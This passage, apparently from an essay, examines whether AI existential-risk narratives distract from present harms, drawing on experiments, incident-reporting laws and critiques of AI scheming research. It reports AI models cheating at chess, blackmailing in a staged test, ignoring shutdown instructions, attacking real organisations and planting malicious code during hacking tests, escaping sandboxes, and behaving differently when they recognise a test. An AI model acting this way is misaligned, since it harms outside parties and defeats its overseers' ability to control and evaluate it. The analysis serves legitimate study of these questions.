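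*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For each supposed effect, a critic has to show that it happened, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it drew effort away from present harms. Investment did rise, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors, and the resulting boom then made more people worry about extinction. The paper also points out that companies show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. These are good objections to an argument that often assumes causation without showing it, but they don't show that the effect is absent.

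In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), an essay for TIME, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan replied more simply that people can discuss both kinds of danger. That is clearly possible, but whether people do so is an open question.

### Testing the charge on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, two with Americans and one split between Americans and Britons. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*.

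In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was and how much impact it would have. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

| What people rated after reading about existential risk | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | Up 0.28 on a 5-point scale, then up 0.25 in the repeat |
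| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | Up 0.18 on a 5-point scale, then up 0.12, which was not reliable |
| Impact of immediate harms | Down 0.42 on a 10-point scale, then up 0.11, which was not reliable |

The drop of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics. It was not quite statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (*p* = .051), and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In that experiment, people in every group also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

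For individual worry, these experiments contradict the fourth prediction fairly clearly. Hoes does not seem to have hoped for this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that she called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the study. The post argues that one worry about AI usually reinforces another. The small rise in the second row of the table fits that idea, but it was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test.

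The experiments also don't separate harms with a culprit from harms without one, as the prediction does. Their "immediate" harms include both deepfake pornography, which has a culprit, and biased decisions, which may not. No participants read about drift or about several models making the same mistake. They also read only five headlines, so the results give little evidence about the effect that years of films and front pages might have.

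### News space, money and laws

People can give two dangers a rating of ten each, so ratings don't require the kind of choice an editor makes when two stories could fill the same place on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which is closer to that choice, but their published conclusion is based on the ratings.

Even a count of news stories could mislead. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 stories about AI in one year, 2 of them about rogue machines. The next year it runs 50, 20 of them about rogue machines. The number of stories about everything else has risen from 18 to 30, but their share of the coverage has fallen from 90 to 60 per cent. This could be read as either growth or displacement, because the figures alone don't show how many other stories the paper would have run without the ones about rogue machines.

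*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating language models as human, reaches much the same view. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but says the finding does not settle how institutions set agendas, spend money and decide what to regulate. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

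Laws on reporting AI incidents offer some evidence on this point. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's 2025 law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 apply to only a handful of developers of the most advanced models. They cover catastrophes, security breaches and events in which people lose control of a model. Neither would require a hospital to report that its sepsis alarm had become inaccurate. The European Union's AI Act also covers "high-risk" systems, but its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

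So two American states have required companies to report incidents that resemble a rogue AI, but not gradual failures. This may not be displacement, though it looks like it, because lawmakers who had never heard of rogue AI might have passed no reporting law at all. A rule that covers a few large companies is also easier to pass than one that covers every hospital and employer. Colorado had already passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, though the state later postponed it. The fourth prediction remains untested for news space, money and lawmaking.

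### Whether the rogue machine is good publicity

The framing may even help, if people drawn to the subject by fear of rogue AI stay to learn about duller problems. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, notes that existential risk had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. At about the same time, Britain set up an institute to test AI models. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has since published work on much less dramatic subjects, including a sharp criticism of research on scheming machines.

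But alarm among governments is different from a public movement, and the evidence on the public is less encouraging. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They say that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more, a claim they tested on 1,063 people.

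If they are right, the supposed competition for attention is rather odd, because unemployment is ahead of rogue AI, even though rogue AI has the best villain. That order also agrees with the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. A vivid story may be easier to tell than to act on. One researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in popular books on superintelligence, but added that being easy to talk about doesn't make something the greatest risk.

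### Research on scheming

Good examples support the third prediction, that people retell faults as decisions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, examines research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's makers did not intend. One of the most quoted examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, in which the model supposedly hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and lied to the worker about being blind. The *New York Times* later mentioned it in an article headed "How Could AI Destroy Humanity". People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model couldn't do.

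Summerfield and colleagues compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence of real language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

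Critics of research on AI scheming say that researchers rely too much on anecdotes, often lack proper comparisons, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe results in language that assumes intentions. For example, if a model is told both to solve as many problems as possible and to shut itself down, and it sometimes ignores the shutdown instruction, a researcher may report that it resists being switched off. But a model told to recommend one dessert might waver in the same way after reading that another was better, and nobody would call that a threat.

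The criticism is strongest when researchers design an experiment that steers the model into acting like a villain. In one well-known experiment, a model blackmailed an employee after learning about his affair, but the researchers had ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal. The result shows that a model can blackmail someone, but it is much weaker evidence of how often models would do so elsewhere. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly.

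They accept some of the evidence for scheming and don't claim that it is impossible. For example, they agree that a model called o3 cheated when it tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of its chess games against a much stronger program. But they object that the same study also counted unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, when some could just have been bad moves.

People retell process faults as machine decisions, but no one has counted how often. Counting would require comparing a sample of news stories with the technical report behind each one.

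### When a machine really does act

A year after that criticism, in July 2026, the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one attempt, the model tried to plant malicious code in software that outsiders used.

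Arghire (2026) reported this for SecurityWeek under the headline *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. The following month, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentioned the models' history of "going rogue in testing". In Burke's terms, both phrases describe the agent but omit the scene. The testers had deliberately left the internet connection on, which was then their normal practice, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

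But the agent played a large part here. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. These results weaken the excuse that Mythos 5 had mistaken reality for a game. The study also meets some of Summerfield and colleagues' demands, since it repeats tests and compares several models.

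In a second group of incidents, the fault in the process was clearer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to it. Someone could describe this as a machine breaking into companies or as a contractor misconfiguring a test, but either account alone would omit part of what happened.

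OpenAI's case was harder to blame on the set-up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Systems like these are *goal-directed*, meaning they select actions because those actions lead towards some result. That doesn't make them *malicious*, which would mean wanting the harm for its own sake. Mythos 5's attack was a step in a plan to get the protected data, whereas the pollution in Knobe's chairman example was a side effect. A closer comparison is a burglar who breaks a window to reach the jewellery. He has nothing against the window, but he breaks it on purpose, so the damage isn't agentless.

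Rogue-AI framing is therefore partly accurate. The machine acted against people's interests, but its aim came from its assigned task. HAL 9000 is a better model for this than a machine that hates people. The distinction matters for prevention because developers can try to change what training rewards, and testers can cut off internet access. But the absence of malice is limited comfort, since a capable system may still look for a way around each barrier.

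The behaviour can also change quickly. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reported for Help Net Security on tests in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off environment for running software. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. Better behaviour can also be news. Pogorelec's headline mentioned the improvement, as did that of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

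Part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to act differently because of it, in 43 per cent of a separate set of audits. The figure for another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, was 36 per cent. Anthropic said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour. Opus 5.5 did almost as well in the sandbox, at 3.3 per cent, which suggests that test awareness doesn't fully explain the improvement, though the two sets of tests are hard to compare.

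Outside tests, such behaviour seems to be very rare. In a September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, the version before 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it had found certain oversteps in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. They were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no openly malicious actions. At that rate, a billion responses could still include up to 100,000 oversteps. A reporter could write about any one of them as a machine that disobeyed, but noticing that the rate had doubled would require statistical analysis.
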